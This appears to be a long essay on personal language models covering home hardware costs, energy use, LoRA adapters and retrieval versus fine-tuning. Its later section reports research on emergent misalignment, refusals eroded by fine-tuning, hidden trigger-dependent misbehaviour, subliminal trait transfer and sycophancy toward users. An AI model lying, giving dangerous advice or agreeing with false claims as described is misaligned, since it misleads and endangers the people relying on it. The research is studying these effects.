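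The best financial argument for a home machine is very heavy use. Whitehouse (2026), in *Why locally hosted models are not the answer*, repeats an estimate that hardware often pays for itself above roughly 5 million tokens a day. If these are all output tokens, that is 58 a second, day and night, which is more than the $3,000 machine can produce for one user. The estimate makes more sense for AI agents, which take in far more tokens than they produce. Running several agents at once also lets a home machine batch requests a little, which lowers the cost per token.

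### The owner's time

None of these prices includes the time a person spends installing and repairing the system. Suppose she needs 10 hours to set up the model and one hour a month to keep it working, and values her time at $25 an hour. Over four years this comes to $1,450. Spread over the 263 million tokens from an hour of use a day, it adds $5.50 per million, more than any hosted price above. Some people enjoy this work and would count it as a hobby. Hosted services also take some time, for instance to find the privacy settings, but far less.

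A lack of expertise can also waste good hardware. Javat and Kazakov's four-bit model ran at 151 tokens a second with the newer of the two engines in Nvidia's software and at 93 with the older. The older engine started answering slightly sooner, so a beginner might easily pick it. They also found that compressing an 8-billion-parameter model into Nvidia's new four-bit format needed more than the RTX 5090's 32 gigabytes of memory. Most owners have to download a version that somebody else has compressed, and Nvidia publishes only a limited list. This is inconvenient for anyone who has fine-tuned her own model, because nobody else will have compressed it.

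Simpler programs exist, but they can create a new dependence. The Mozilla.ai writer complains that the popular LM Studio is closed source, and that Ollama stores models in a format that only Ollama can read. Llamafile puts the model and the program into one file that needs no installation. The writer concedes that this makes switching models clumsier, and that llamafile is slower than the best software on Apple computers.

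### How much energy does a token take?

*Energy Efficiency of Locally Deployed LLMs* (Zähl, Dalipaj and colleagues, 2026) ran 18 small models on an RTX 4060 Ti gaming card and sampled its power twice a second. Chung and colleagues measured server chips running software that handles many requests at once. *GreenBench* (Kannan, Firke and colleagues, 2026) used a MacBook Pro. *AgentStop* (2026) cites measurements of about 3 milliamp-hours per 100 output tokens on an iPhone 14 Pro, or roughly 0.4 joules per token at a normal battery voltage.

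| Device | Model size | Joules per token | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone 14 Pro | 2B | about 0.4 | Battery use |
| RTX 4060 Ti | 0.5B | 0.27 | Graphics card only |
| RTX 4060 Ti | 7B | 2.48 | Graphics card only |
| MacBook Pro (M4 Pro) | 7B | 0.20 | An assumed 10 watts for the whole laptop |
| B200 server, chat | 32B | 0.15 | Server chip only |
| B200 server, reasoning | 32B | 0.31 | Server chip only |

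The server uses about a sixteenth as much energy per token as the gaming card, even though its model is more than four times the size. Chung and colleagues say AI chips account for 50% to 70% of a data centre's power, so counting the rest of the data centre could raise the server's figure for chat to as much as 0.30 joules per token. The gaming card's figure also leaves out the rest of the PC.

Kannan and colleagues conclude the opposite, that the laptop is 30 to 40 times as efficient as data-centre chips, but their numbers are hard to believe. The laptop reads 273 gigabytes a second and the 7B model fills 4.7 gigabytes, so it shouldn't exceed 58 tokens a second, yet they report 96.9 on one task. They also took the 10-watt figure from Apple's specifications rather than measuring it, and they didn't account for data-centre chips serving many users at once. Even if their figure of 0.20 joules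 were right, the batched server would need only about 0.22 to 0.30, including the rest of the data centre, to run a model more than four times the size.

Apple's computers seem to be efficient when each machine serves one person. Javat and Kazakov found that, with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, an M3 Ultra produced up to 23 times as many tokens per joule as an RTX 5090. *Cross-Family Speculative Decoding for Polish Language Models on Apple Silicon* (2026) estimates from rated power that Nvidia's L4 server card uses 2.4 times as much energy per token as an M2 Pro. According to the paper, the M2 Pro's advantage largely disappears when servers handle many requests together.

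Saad-Falcon and colleagues provide the most direct comparison, because they ran the same models on a Mac with an M4 Max chip and on a server with a B200. With one user each, the B200 got 1.6 to 2.3 times as much accuracy per joule as the M4 Max. With 64 users on the B200, its advantage for the 8-billion-parameter model grows to about 27-fold, close to Goedecke's rough estimate of 30. But the study's results imply that the Mac drew about 350 watts, while the lowest power rating on its hardware list, probably the Mac's, is 145 watts. At 145 watts, the 27-fold advantage would fall to about 11-fold.

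A server handling few requests at once loses much of this advantage. *Position* (2026) gives an energy use of 3.5 joules per token for models of about 65 billion parameters on an H100 server chip processing only eight requests at a time, or 1.2 joules with four-bit weights.

Phones use less energy per answer than desktop computers. In tests by Saad-Falcon and colleagues, an iPhone 16 Pro used about 350 joules to answer a question with a compressed 4-billion-parameter model, while a workstation graphics card used 550. The phone took 37 seconds and the card took 2.5. Users may still notice the battery draining faster. According to *EnerInfer* (2026), polishing a text on a phone draws more than 138% of the power needed to send the job to a server.

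The length of an answer can affect energy use as much as where the model runs. On Chung's server, the 32B model used 95 joules for an average chat reply and 2,192 for a problem it reasoned about at length. The 7B model on the gaming card averaged 821 joules per prompt. Turning off unnecessary reasoning may therefore save more energy than changing machines.

A home machine also uses power while idle. In Zähl's test, the graphics card drew about 20 watts with a 7B model loaded but idle, and 119 watts while answering. If the PC stays on all day with the model loaded and answers for one hour in total, the card uses about 0.12 kilowatt-hours answering and 0.46 idling, almost four times as much. The card would draw some of that idle power even without a model loaded.

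### Would local models ease the strain on the grid?

Raffel is probably right that local models would spread out the demand for power. But if people ran the same models at home, total demand would rise, as Glyph expects.

Suppose a data centre draws 100 megawatts and home computers need 11 times as much energy for the same work. Moving all of that work into 10 million homes would add an average of 110 watts to each home's demand. That is less than a gaming PC uses, so most household connections could easily cope. No utility would have to build a large new connection for a single site, and nobody would need methane generators like xAI's while that connection was missing. But power stations would have to supply 1,100 megawatts instead of 100, and probably more in the evening, when many people are at home and demand is already high.

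Raffel's hope for cleaner power is also doubtful. A person with solar panels can run a laptop on them during the day, but most homes use whatever mix of power their grid supplies. A company can choose to build a data centre next to a dam or a wind farm, though many don't.

Total energy use could fall if people switched to smaller models when they moved from data centres to home computers. Saad-Falcon and colleagues simulated a day with 80.2 million questions, in which software sent the easier ones to small models on Macs and the rest to a 235-billion-parameter model on a server. If the software routed 80% of the questions correctly, the system used 64% less energy than one that sent everything to the large model. But the researchers attribute most of the saving to the smaller models, not to the Macs. A data centre could run the same small models in batches, as Goedecke recommends, and would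 presumably save even more.

*LM-METER* (Wang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) makes a different environmental argument for local models. It cites an estimate that serving GPT-4 to the whole world for 5% of the day would take about 100 million H100 chips, and concludes that more of the work has to move to phones and other personal devices. People already own billions of these, so using them could avoid manufacturing some new server chips. The argument holds for a small model on an existing phone, but not for a new $6,000 laptop that sits idle for 23 hours a day.

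## Experiments on training a model on one person's data

A home computer that can run a language model may also be able to train one. But training takes more memory and effort, so it is worth doing only if it gives the owner something that searching her documents doesn't. Drago and Laine hope it will capture her tacit knowledge, Raffel hopes it will capture her voice and taste, and Gwern hopes it will capture nearly everything about her. The experiments so far best support Raffel's hope. A trained model can imitate a writer's style very well, but searching the person's files works better on most of the other personal tasks that researchers have tried.

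### How an adapter works

Most of a model's weights are in large grids of numbers called matrices. A matrix *W* with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has 16,777,216 weights. It turns a list of 4,096 numbers, *x*, into another list of the same length, *Wx*. Full training can change every weight in *W*.

LoRA, the usual adapter method, keeps *W* fixed and learns a correction to it. The correction is the product of two thin matrices: *B*, with 4,096 rows and *r* columns, and *A*, with *r* rows and 4,096 columns. The model then computes

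*Wx* + *B*(*Ax*).

The number *r* is the adapter's rank. At rank 16, *A* reduces the 4,096 incoming numbers to 16, and *B* expands those 16 back to 4,096. Together, *A* and *B* have 2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072 weights, 0.78% as many as *W*. The product *BA* has the same dimensions as *W*, so the adapter can change every entry, but its effect on the output depends only on those 16 numbers. A higher rank allows more complicated changes and takes more memory.

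Salemi and Zamani (2024), in *Comparing Retrieval-Augmentation and Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, calculate that a rank-8 adapter for an 11-billion-parameter model takes up 55 megabytes, compared with 45 gigabytes for the model itself. The owner can keep several adapters for different purposes and delete any she dislikes without changing the original model.

Adapters also save a lot of memory during training. For each weight it changes, a typical training program stores a gradient (which tells it how to adjust the weight), two running averages of past gradients, and a more precise copy of the weight. At common precisions, these take 14 bytes, on top of two bytes for the weight itself. For a model with 8 billion parameters and an adapter with 40 million, the arithmetic looks like this:

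| What the program stores | Full training | Adapter training |
|---|---|---|
| Model's weights | 16 GB | 16 GB |
| Adapter's weights | none | 0.08 GB |
| Gradients | 16 GB | 0.08 GB |
| Running averages | 64 GB | 0.32 GB |
| Precise copies | 32 GB | 0.16 GB |
| Total | 128 GB | about 16.6 GB |

Both methods also need working memory for the training text, but the adapter should still fit on a 24-gigabyte gaming card, while full training needs at least two 80-gigabyte data-centre cards. Storing the fixed weights at four bits would cut them from 16 gigabytes to about 4, so a much cheaper card might be enough. Hugging Face recommends an 80-gigabyte card for training an adapter on Muse Glimmer at 16 bits because the fixed weights alone fill most of the card.

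### Searching a person's files usually beats training on them

Researchers often test personalisation with LaMP, a benchmark of seven small tasks. Each test case comes with one person's history, such as the films they have tagged or the emails they have written. The average length of a history varies by task, from 16 tweets to 205 news articles.

For each person, Salemi and Zamani trained a separate adapter on that person's history alone, going over it 50 times. For comparison, they left the model unchanged and had software find four relevant items in the history and add them to the input. They also tried both methods together. Four of the tasks show the pattern, with the best adapter size for each:

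| Task | No personal data | Adapter | Retrieval | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess which of two papers a researcher cites (accuracy) | 50.2% | 50.6% | 67.2% | 67.1% |
| Guess the tag a person gives a film (accuracy) | 35.9% | 36.0% | 43.0% | 43.1% |
| Write the subject line of an email (word overlap) | 33.5% | 34.3% | 43.3% | 43.7% |
| Rewrite a tweet in the person's style (word overlap) | 44.9% | 44.9% | 46.1% | 46.0% |

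Across all seven tasks, retrieval improved on the unpersonalised model by an average of 14.92%, adapters by 1.07%, and the combination by 15.98%.

Part of retrieval's lead comes from a search tool that chooses the best of several search methods for each question. With ordinary keyword search, the published scores imply an average gain of about 8%, which is still far more than the 1% from training. On tweets and the titles of academic papers, however, keyword search did slightly worse than using no personal data.

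The comparison disadvantaged the adapters in other ways too. In the citation task, a researcher's history contains her own papers, not a list of her past choices. So Salemi and Zamani trained the model to write an abstract from a title, then tested whether it could guess which paper she would cite. Unsurprisingly, this training hardly helped.

The histories were also very short. If the saved emails were about as long as the test emails, each email writer supplied roughly 25,000 tokens, and the average tweeter supplied fewer than 500. Adapters helped more when people had longer histories. They helped most with emails, which came from a private collection that the base model had probably never been trained on. Since most people's letters are private too, LaMP may underestimate how much training could help them.

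Averages also hide differences between people. *Fast and Accurate* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) grouped users by how similar the items in their histories were. Training did noticeably worse than retrieval for people with varied histories, and adding it to retrieval made the results worse than retrieval alone. For people whose histories kept returning to the same subjects, training did about as well as retrieval.

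Retrieval also slows answers, because the model has to read the extra text first. With four retrieved items, answers took more than twice as long as with an adapter alone. Yang and colleagues therefore split each person's history, training an adapter on the tightly grouped part and leaving the rest searchable. A new question goes straight to the adapted model if it resembles the grouped part closely enough, and otherwise the software searches first. This gave the best answers in their tests and was 14.4% to 46.6% faster than the most accurate of the other methods. For the woman with the kidney letters, it might mean training on the ten years of reports from one clinic and searching for the single letter about her knee.

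Retrieval doesn't require giving the profile to a provider either. In *Improving User Privacy in Personalized Generation*, Salemi (2026), again working with Zamani, has a hosted model draft an answer a few tokens at a time, seeing nothing about the user except her question. A small local model that can search her profile checks the draft. If it assigns a token a much lower probability than its own first choice, it replaces it and sends the corrected text back for the hosted model to continue.

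This method did not require training a model on the user's files, and the result was 90.3% to 95.7% as good as giving the hosted model the full profile, though the home model wrote only about 9% of the tokens. The provider still sees the question and the corrections, which in simulated attacks revealed 1.5% to 3.5% more than the question alone.

When small models do need training, they may need it for a general skill. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Privacy-Preserving and Personalized Smart Homes via Tailored Small Language Models*, built a home assistant on an 8-billion-parameter model. The original model was bad at working out which devices a vague request involved. Asked to start a party and let the guests in, it might pick the lights and the music but leave out the door. Training on commands that people had set up themselves improved its scores by less than 10%. Training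 on a large set of examples from GPT-4 helped much more, though the assistant still did worse than GPT-4.

The assistant stores the household's preferences separately, by writing a short profile entry at the end of each conversation that it can look up later. So Huang and colleagues used training to teach the model about homes in general, and retrieval to tell it about this home.

### How much of a personal adapter is personal?

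Early work on "one adapter per user" trained each person's adapter from scratch. *Instant Personalized Large Language Model Adaptation via Hypernetwork* (2025) argues that this takes a lot of computing power when there are many users, because the program has to go over each person's history repeatedly. It proposes a second neural network that produces an adapter directly from a description of the person. *Beyond Retrieval* (2026) explains that a language model first summarises the person's history, and the network then turns the summary into a full set of adapter weights. This removes the need to train an adapter for each new user.

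Such a network can work only if people's adapters have a lot in common, and they apparently do. In *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?*, Sui, Malla and colleagues (2026) looked for patterns in one group of users' adapters and checked how well these described other users' adapters. Out of about 4,096 directions, 32 accounted for 54% to 68% of the size of the changes in the second group's adapters, compared with less than 1% for random directions.

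Sui and colleagues then built a system around the shared part. They trained a bank of small adapter pieces on many people's data. For a new user, the system chooses pieces that suit her history, adjusts the mixture for each question, and fits only eight numbers to her, compared with 4.19 million per user for the private adapters they tested. It beat private adapters, retrieval and the other methods they compared on all 12 measures across six LaMP tasks. In predicting the star rating a person would give a product, its error on one measure was 11.4% lower than the best rival's.

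This fits Gwern's guess that the main differences between people's personalities and values might take only kilobits to describe. Eight numbers at 32 bits each are 256 bits, although the system also uses the person's history to choose the shared pieces. But guessing a star rating is much easier than knowing what somebody wants out of life.

The result is a problem for anyone who wants a model made without pooled data, because somebody had to collect other people's histories to train the shared pieces. Salemi and Zamani avoided methods like this because one user's information might leak to another. In principle, a university could train the pieces on volunteers' data and publish them, and the woman could then fit her eight numbers at home without sending her letters anywhere. She would still depend on whoever made the pieces, as she already does on Meta for Muse Glimmer.

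### Imitating a writer

The best evidence for training comes from literary writing. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked 28 writers from leading American creative-writing programmes to imitate award-winning authors such as Han Kang and Salman Rushdie in passages of up to 450 words. They gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro the same task and instructions, which included 20 excerpts from the author's work, a description of the author's style, and a detailed account of what should happen in the passage.

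Chakrabarty and colleagues also fine-tuned 30 copies of GPT-4o, each on the complete works of one living author. They cut the books into excerpts of 250 to 650 words, had GPT-4o describe the content of each excerpt, and trained each copy to produce the excerpts from their descriptions. They left out the passages they later used in the test.

The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers compared pairs of passages without knowing which came from an AI. The table gives the share of comparisons in which they chose the AI's passage. The percentages for prompting are calculated from the published odds ratios.

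| Readers and question | AI with instructions only | AI fine-tuned on the author |
|---|---|---|
| Expert writers: closer to the author's style? | about 29% | 74% |
| Expert writers: better written? | about 27% | 58% |
| General readers: closer to the author's style? | about 51% | 80% |
| General readers: better written? | about 57% | 70% |

Experts strongly preferred human imitations of an author to the AI's until the researchers trained the model on the author's work. Including twenty excerpts in the prompt wasn't enough, which supports Gwern's complaint that he can't get a chatbot to write like him by pasting in 100,000 tokens of his work. Fine-tuning helped partly by removing the clichés typical of chatbot prose. An AI detector flagged 97% of the passages from the prompted models but only 3% of those from the fine-tuned ones.

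These results are impressive, but each of the 30 fine-tuned models wrote only one passage for the test, and the passages were compared with the work of talented imitators rather than that of the authors themselves. Because the prompt described what should happen in the passage, the test shows that a model can learn a writer's voice, not that it can think of what she would say. Gwern's own test is harder because the model must write a whole essay from a single sentence.

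Training each model and generating 100,000 words cost between $25 and $276, with a median of $81. The expert writers would charge about $25,000 for a manuscript of that length, though the $81 doesn't include the human work of turning raw output into a book. At the prices Chakrabarty and colleagues used, the median bill pays for about 3.1 million tokens of training, and the smallest for about 900,000. The books contained fewer tokens than this if the program went over them more than once. Imitations of authors with more text were no better.

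Someone who writes 500 words of email a day produces about 240,000 tokens a year, so she would reach the smaller figure in under four years and the median in about 13. It is much less clear that training would work as well on her emails. A novelist's style is distinctive and carefully edited, which may be why readers can recognise it. LaMP's emails and tweets are closer to ordinary writing, and adapters gained little or nothing on them. But LaMP's score counts the words the model's text shares with what the person wrote, so a good imitation in different words would score low.

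The models were also personal only in the data used to fine-tune them. OpenAI ran the training and kept the weights, so a novelist who used this method would have to send the company her complete works and couldn't take the model elsewhere. Chakrabarty and colleagues tried the open-weight Llama 3.1 but found it poor at following long instructions. Today's open-weight models are much better, so a similar experiment on a home computer might well succeed, although this one doesn't prove that it would.

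The experiment supports Raffel's case for the technology but weakens his case for earning income from it. The "Colin model" earns money because only Colin can supply it. Chakrabarty and colleagues bought ordinary e-books and used them to imitate 30 authors without their help. Anyone with Colin's published writing and $81 could try the same. The researchers argue that US copyright law shouldn't treat this kind of training as fair use, so once again a person's income may depend more on the law than on owning her own model.

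### Why facts work better in the input

Suppose the woman trains a model on the sentence "Dr Osei is my kidney consultant." The model may then answer correctly when she asks who Dr Osei is, but fail when she asks who her kidney consultant is. Models trained on "A is B" often fail to learn that B is A, which researchers call the reversal curse. They make this error much less often when the sentence is in the input.

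Gwern, who wants to train models on everything about their owners, concedes that fine-tuning on data works less well than putting the same data in the input. He also mentions "negation neglect", in which training fails to teach a model the "not" in a sentence. For example, a model trained on "I must not take ibuprofen" could learn that its owner should take ibuprofen, which could be dangerous.

His explanation, which he presents as his own reading of the research, is that training stores each fact along with the wording that led to it, so the model finds the fact again only if a later question resembles that wording closely enough. When the fact is in the input instead, the model can compare it directly with every part of the question, and can do so many times if it reasons at length.

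If this is right, the remedy is to train on each fact in many forms. Software could turn one hospital letter into dozens of paraphrases, questions and answers, including reversed ones. Gwern cites several studies in which methods like this narrow the gap. But the owner has to repeat this whenever a fact changes. If her dose goes from 10 milligrams to 5, she can replace one document in a searchable folder in a few seconds, while the old dose may remain in the model's weights in dozens of forms.

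Training can also damage what the model already knew. The same weights serve many purposes, and a program that adjusts them to predict her letters better has no reason to protect the model's French or its arithmetic. Researchers call the result catastrophic forgetting. The usual defence is replay, which mixes some older material into the new training:

total error = error on her letters + *λ* × error on older, general text

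The number *λ* sets how much the older text matters. A change that helps with her letters but ruins the model's French raises the second term, so the program tends to avoid it. Gwern considers forgetting largely solved for big models, since they have spare capacity and replay may add as little as 5% to the computation. The owner can use public collections of web text in place of Meta's original training data. An adapter is a further safeguard because she can switch it off.

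### Learning all day

Gwern wants the weights to keep changing mainly so that the owner's corrections last. He finds that corrections kept as instructions in a notes file pile up, take up room in the input and sometimes backfire. He also thinks search can't find something the owner doesn't know to look for.

He estimates that continual training would take at least three times as much computing as ordinary use, because working out how to adjust the weights takes about twice as much as producing the output. He thinks a smaller model might make up for this, since a model that has learned about its owner needs less text in its input.

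The LaMP results don't refute him. His gigabyte of text is roughly 250 million tokens, or 10,000 times as much as the average LaMP user's emails. He would also have the model ask its owner questions, while LaMP's adapters were trained only on the user's existing history. Chakrabarty's results suggest that he may need far less than a gigabyte to reproduce his style.

But he needs corrections to carry over to new situations, and his own account of trained facts gives a reason to doubt that they will. If he corrects the model for emailing the wrong David, it might learn to check which David he means, or only learn about that one email. A model that keeps learning could pick up bad habits, such as flattery. It might also repeat secrets from its training text, though *Evaluating Memorization in Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning* found this risk lower with adapters than with standard fine-tuning.

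Hardware, at least, no longer rules out training a model on one person's data. *LOCAL* (Liu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that lets a model answer questions and learn on the same 24-gigabyte gaming card. With a 7-billion-parameter model and a rank-4 adapter, memory use peaked at 21.6 to 23.5 gigabytes. The program monitors what happens after each answer, such as a follow-up question or a failed action. The model then judges whether the answer helped, and the program uses these judgements to train the adapter in the background.

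One difficulty is that the same card has to handle both requests and learning. In simulated customer-service tasks, users hardly waited for the card when there was no learning. With the judging switched on, the slowest 5% of requests waited at least 1.4 seconds. Adding training raised this to 4.1 seconds. Letting the user interrupt the training reduced it to 2.7 seconds but slowed training by about a fifth. Another approach, which stopped the model, trained it and restarted it, took about 12 seconds each time.

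Updating the adapter also invalidates the results stored in the model's working memory. LOCAL labels each result with the version of the adapter that produced it. While the card is idle, LOCAL recalculates the results it predicts will be needed most, then switches to the new adapter. This cut the average time to process the text of the first request after an update from 1.06 to 0.79 seconds.

In one run, LOCAL updated the adapter 34 times while continuing to answer, so a gaming computer can keep training a model while its owner uses it. But Liu and colleagues measured only waiting times, memory and the amount of training. They don't claim that the answers got better, and we can't tell from their results whether the owner would notice any benefit.

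### What to put in the weights

"Knowing you" covers several different things, and they don't all need the same method.

| What the model should know | What seems to work best | How good is the evidence? |
|---|---|---|
| Facts, such as a dose or a doctor's name | Retrieval | Good |
| Choices like ones the person has made before | Retrieval; training as well if the history is large and repetitive | Good, but mostly from small tasks |
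| A writing style | Training | Strong for published authors, weak for everyone else |
| A general skill that the small model lacks | Training on other people's examples | One home assistant |
| Judgement in unfamiliar situations | Unknown | Almost none |

The woman with the kidney letters probably doesn't need to train a model. She wants correct facts from documents she already has, and a local model with a good search tool can provide them. If she also wants it to reply to her consultant in her voice, she could train an adapter on her old emails and keep the letters in a searchable folder.

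Drago and Laine's argument depends on the last row of the table. The tacit knowledge that is supposed to keep people employed is knowing what to do when nothing in the files quite fits, as when a shopkeeper senses that the neighbourhood is ready for a coffee shop. Neither LaMP nor imitating a novelist from a plot summary tests this. A fair test would give the same new decisions to a personally trained model and to a general model with access to the same files, then compare their answers with what the person decided and how it turned out.

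## Experiments on unwanted effects of fine-tuning and on reading what a model has learned

A woman who trains a model on her old emails knows what data she used and can judge whether its replies sound like her, but she can't see what else the training changed. Training adjusts millions of numbers together, and the changes that make the model write like her might also affect how it handles a dangerous request or a false belief. Critics of personal models object that nobody can tell how such a model has changed. Experiments give this objection a good deal of support, though most of them used data very unlike personal email.

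### Harmless data can weaken refusals

Companies train chat models to refuse some requests, such as for help making a weapon. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) showed in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that fine-tuning on ordinary data can undo part of this training. They fine-tuned Llama-2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo on public collections of everyday instructions with helpful answers, then tested them on 330 harmful requests. Both models became less safe, but the effect was smaller than when the researchers deliberately trained models on harmful examples.

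Newer experiments show the same weakness. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) report that models that had refused nearly every harmful request gave unsafe answers to as many as 85.7% of them after training on only 100 harmless examples, the worst result across several models and datasets. Accuracy on science questions fell by only about 10%, so an owner who tested only her model's abilities might not notice the unsafe answers.

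The fine-tuned model apparently still detects harmful requests. When Guo and colleagues measured the signals for refusing and complying layer by layer, the signal for refusing rose as before, but the signal for complying now rose earlier and higher. They conclude that fine-tuning disturbs the last layers, which produce a refusal once a harmful request has been detected. This would explain why the damage is easy to repair. A few examples of proper refusals restored the behaviour, and forcing answers to start with a fixed refusal phrase halved the rate of unsafe answers without further training.

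Adapters, which most home users would train, reduced the damage when there was little training data. This protection weakened as the data grew, so someone who trains on ten years of email probably shouldn't rely on it.

Choosing the training data carefully may help keep a model safe. *DataShield* (2026) scores each harmless example by how far it pushes the model's internal activity towards complying. Models trained on the 1,000 lowest-scoring examples stayed at least as safe as the originals on several tests. Guo and colleagues selected examples by a different measure and found that the choice hardly mattered. Both results can be right if only some measures identify the examples that make a model less safe, but an owner cannot easily tell which measure suits her letters.

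Refusals may not matter to a person who only wants her kidney letter explained, but they matter more if her teenage son uses the same computer or if she asks the model for advice during a crisis. They also matter to anyone who downloads a model that a stranger has fine-tuned. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) points out that organisations may reuse such models without repeating the original safety training. Its sample of public models includes some whose makers deliberately removed the refusals.

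### Bad examples can spread beyond their subject

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow task can also make it misbehave in unrelated conversations, an effect called emergent misalignment. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests with answers that contained security holes. The users hadn't asked for the holes, and the answers didn't mention them. Afterwards the model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with programming. On eight selected open-ended questions, such as how to make a quick buck, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, while the original GPT-4o gave practically none.

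Other researchers have reproduced the effect many times. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) finds that alignment scores fell after training on insecure code in all four model families it tested. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) extends the result to training on wrong advice about subjects including health, law, careers, personal finance and car maintenance. Subtly wrong advice did slightly more damage than obviously wrong advice, and subtle mistakes are also the ones an owner would overlook in her own files.

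The effect also occurs in models small enough for a home computer. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) trained adapters on open-weight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They trained each model on bad answers for one task (giving advice, tutoring, criticising or summarising) in one subject (medicine, finance or sport). The misbehaviour spread to other subjects more than to other tasks. A model trained on bad medical tutoring tended to tutor badly in finance and sport too, but was less likely to misbehave when it criticised something. If this holds for personal models, whatever a model learns from letters is most likely to appear when it writes letters.

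Askin and colleagues also found that further training on good answers from almost any of the twelve combinations brought the misbehaviour close to zero on a broad set of questions.

However, a model can pass such a test and still misbehave. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful chats. On the standard questions, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time, even when 90% of its training data was insecure code. They then asked the same questions but told the model to format its answers as a Python string, which resembled the insecure code in the training data. With only 20% insecure code in the mix, the rate was 22.3% for GPT-4o and 31.2% for GPT-4.1. Training on 10,000 good chats after the insecure code didn't fully remove the effect.

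In another test, the researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers when a user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

This experiment is more worrying for personal models than the original one. Few people have an archive full of bad advice, but many have a mostly decent archive with a bad part, such as two years of furious emails from a divorce. A model trained on it might write pleasant replies except when a message resembled the emails about the ex-husband. Nobody has shown this with real emails, and training on angry emails may not have the same effect as training on poisoned recipes. But the owner would have no reason to test for it unless she thought of the divorce.

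In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's internal activity *before* the narrow training partly predicted which questions it would answer badly afterwards. This helps a little with choosing what to test.

### Traits that travel in harmless-looking text

In subliminal learning, one model passes a trait to another through text that seems unrelated to the trait. An owner would not prevent this by reading every training example and deleting the bad ones.

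*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual experiment. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves wolves and have it continue 10,000 lists of random numbers. They throw out any answer that contains anything besides numbers and train a "student" model on the rest. Then they ask the student for its favourite animal. In one version, Qwen2.5-7B named the wolf 8.9% of the time before training and 50.4% afterwards.

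The effect was fragile. That model was trained with a standard opening instruction ("You are Qwen..."), and the rate fell to 12.9% when the researchers left the instruction out of the test. The effect also varied with the adapter's rank. The preference for cats transferred best at rank 8 and the preference for eagles at rank 64, while little transferred at very low or very high ranks. The effect disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights instead of an adapter.

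Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is a side effect of adapters. That is a concern for home users, who mostly train adapters, often at ranks such as 4, 8 or 16. Earlier researchers, however, reliably produced the effect in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. Nief and colleagues say OpenAI doesn't reveal how that service trains models, but *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* describes it as training all the weights. If so, adapters can't be the only cause.

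Email looks nothing like lists of numbers, but more and more of it is partly written by AI. Personal training may add more AI text, such as paraphrases that help the model retain facts and replies it drafted itself. If the model that wrote this text has learned to flatter, training on its paraphrases of a hospital letter could pass on that tendency even if they contain no flattery.

Askin and colleagues found that a student model can pick up a teacher's misalignment without training on the teacher's text. The students wrote their own answers, and a misaligned teacher only scored each token. They picked up the misalignment more strongly than when they trained on answers the teacher had written. Student and teacher started from the same model, as they would if an owner used one copy of Muse Glimmer to train another. The owner should therefore check how the teacher behaves as well as what it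 writes.

### How much do these datasets resemble a person's files?

| Training data | Unwanted effect | Resemblance to someone's email and notes |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday instructions with helpful answers | Weaker refusals | Different format, but hardly any refusals of dangerous requests in either |
| Thousands of answers with insecure code | Broad misbehaviour | Very low, except perhaps for a careless programmer |
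| Thousands of answers with wrong advice | Broad misbehaviour | Low; real letters contain some wrong advice, but not in every message |
| Good data with a bad part mixed in | Misbehaviour when something resembles the bad part | Fairly high in its mixture, lower in its content |
| Number lists from another model | Hidden preferences | Very low, except where AI wrote part of the archive |

Weakened refusals are probably the most likely of these effects in a personal model, because even harmless training text can cause them. Emergent misalignment seems much less likely, because an ordinary person's emails don't contain thousands of pieces of harmful advice. However, none of these experiments used a real inbox, and the effects could differ from one inbox to the next.

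Gwern knows about these effects but argues that a model's values only have to drift slowly enough not to matter much within one human lifetime. However, Guo's models lost their refusals after fine-tuning on 100 examples, about as many emails as some people send in a week.

### Does a model that knows you agree with you more?

The best evidence here concerns giving a model notes about the user rather than training it on her data. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) tests 14 models on questions where agreeing with the user would be wrong. When a profile of the user came directly before the question, inappropriate agreement rose in every model, by an average of 6.97 percentage points. A long conversation between the profile and the question reduced the effect but didn't remove it. Without a profile, conversation that revealed what the user was like raised inappropriate agreement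 by 1.70 to 2.55 points.

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) also links memory profiles to more agreement, with some exceptions. Profiles did not increase agreement in Llama 4 Scout, possibly because that model was poor at building a profile from earlier chats.

Agreement can take several forms. *OP-Bench* (2026), a test for assistants with memory, separates three:

- accepting a false fact that the user states or implies;
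- confirming a memory that isn't in the assistant's records;
- going along with an exaggerated claim about values.

The second could hurt the woman with the kidney letters. If she writes "as I told you, Dr Osei said ibuprofen was fine", an assistant that tends to agree with its user might confirm a conversation that never took place.

These results count against hosted chatbots with memory as much as against local models with a notes file. *From Preference Data to Personalization* suggests leaving the profile out when a question calls for correction or disagreement. A local user can do this by deleting a few lines from a file or asking the question again without them.

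A personal model in the strict sense might agree with its owner more readily than a model given her profile, since her opinions are part of what it learned to reproduce and she can't remove them by deleting a profile. It might also agree less, if she often argues with people and it learns to argue too. The profile experiments don't show which is more likely, because nobody retrained the models in them. An owner can at least switch her adapter off and ask again. If the original model disagrees with her and the personal one doesn't, she should find out why.

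### Getting private text back out of the weights

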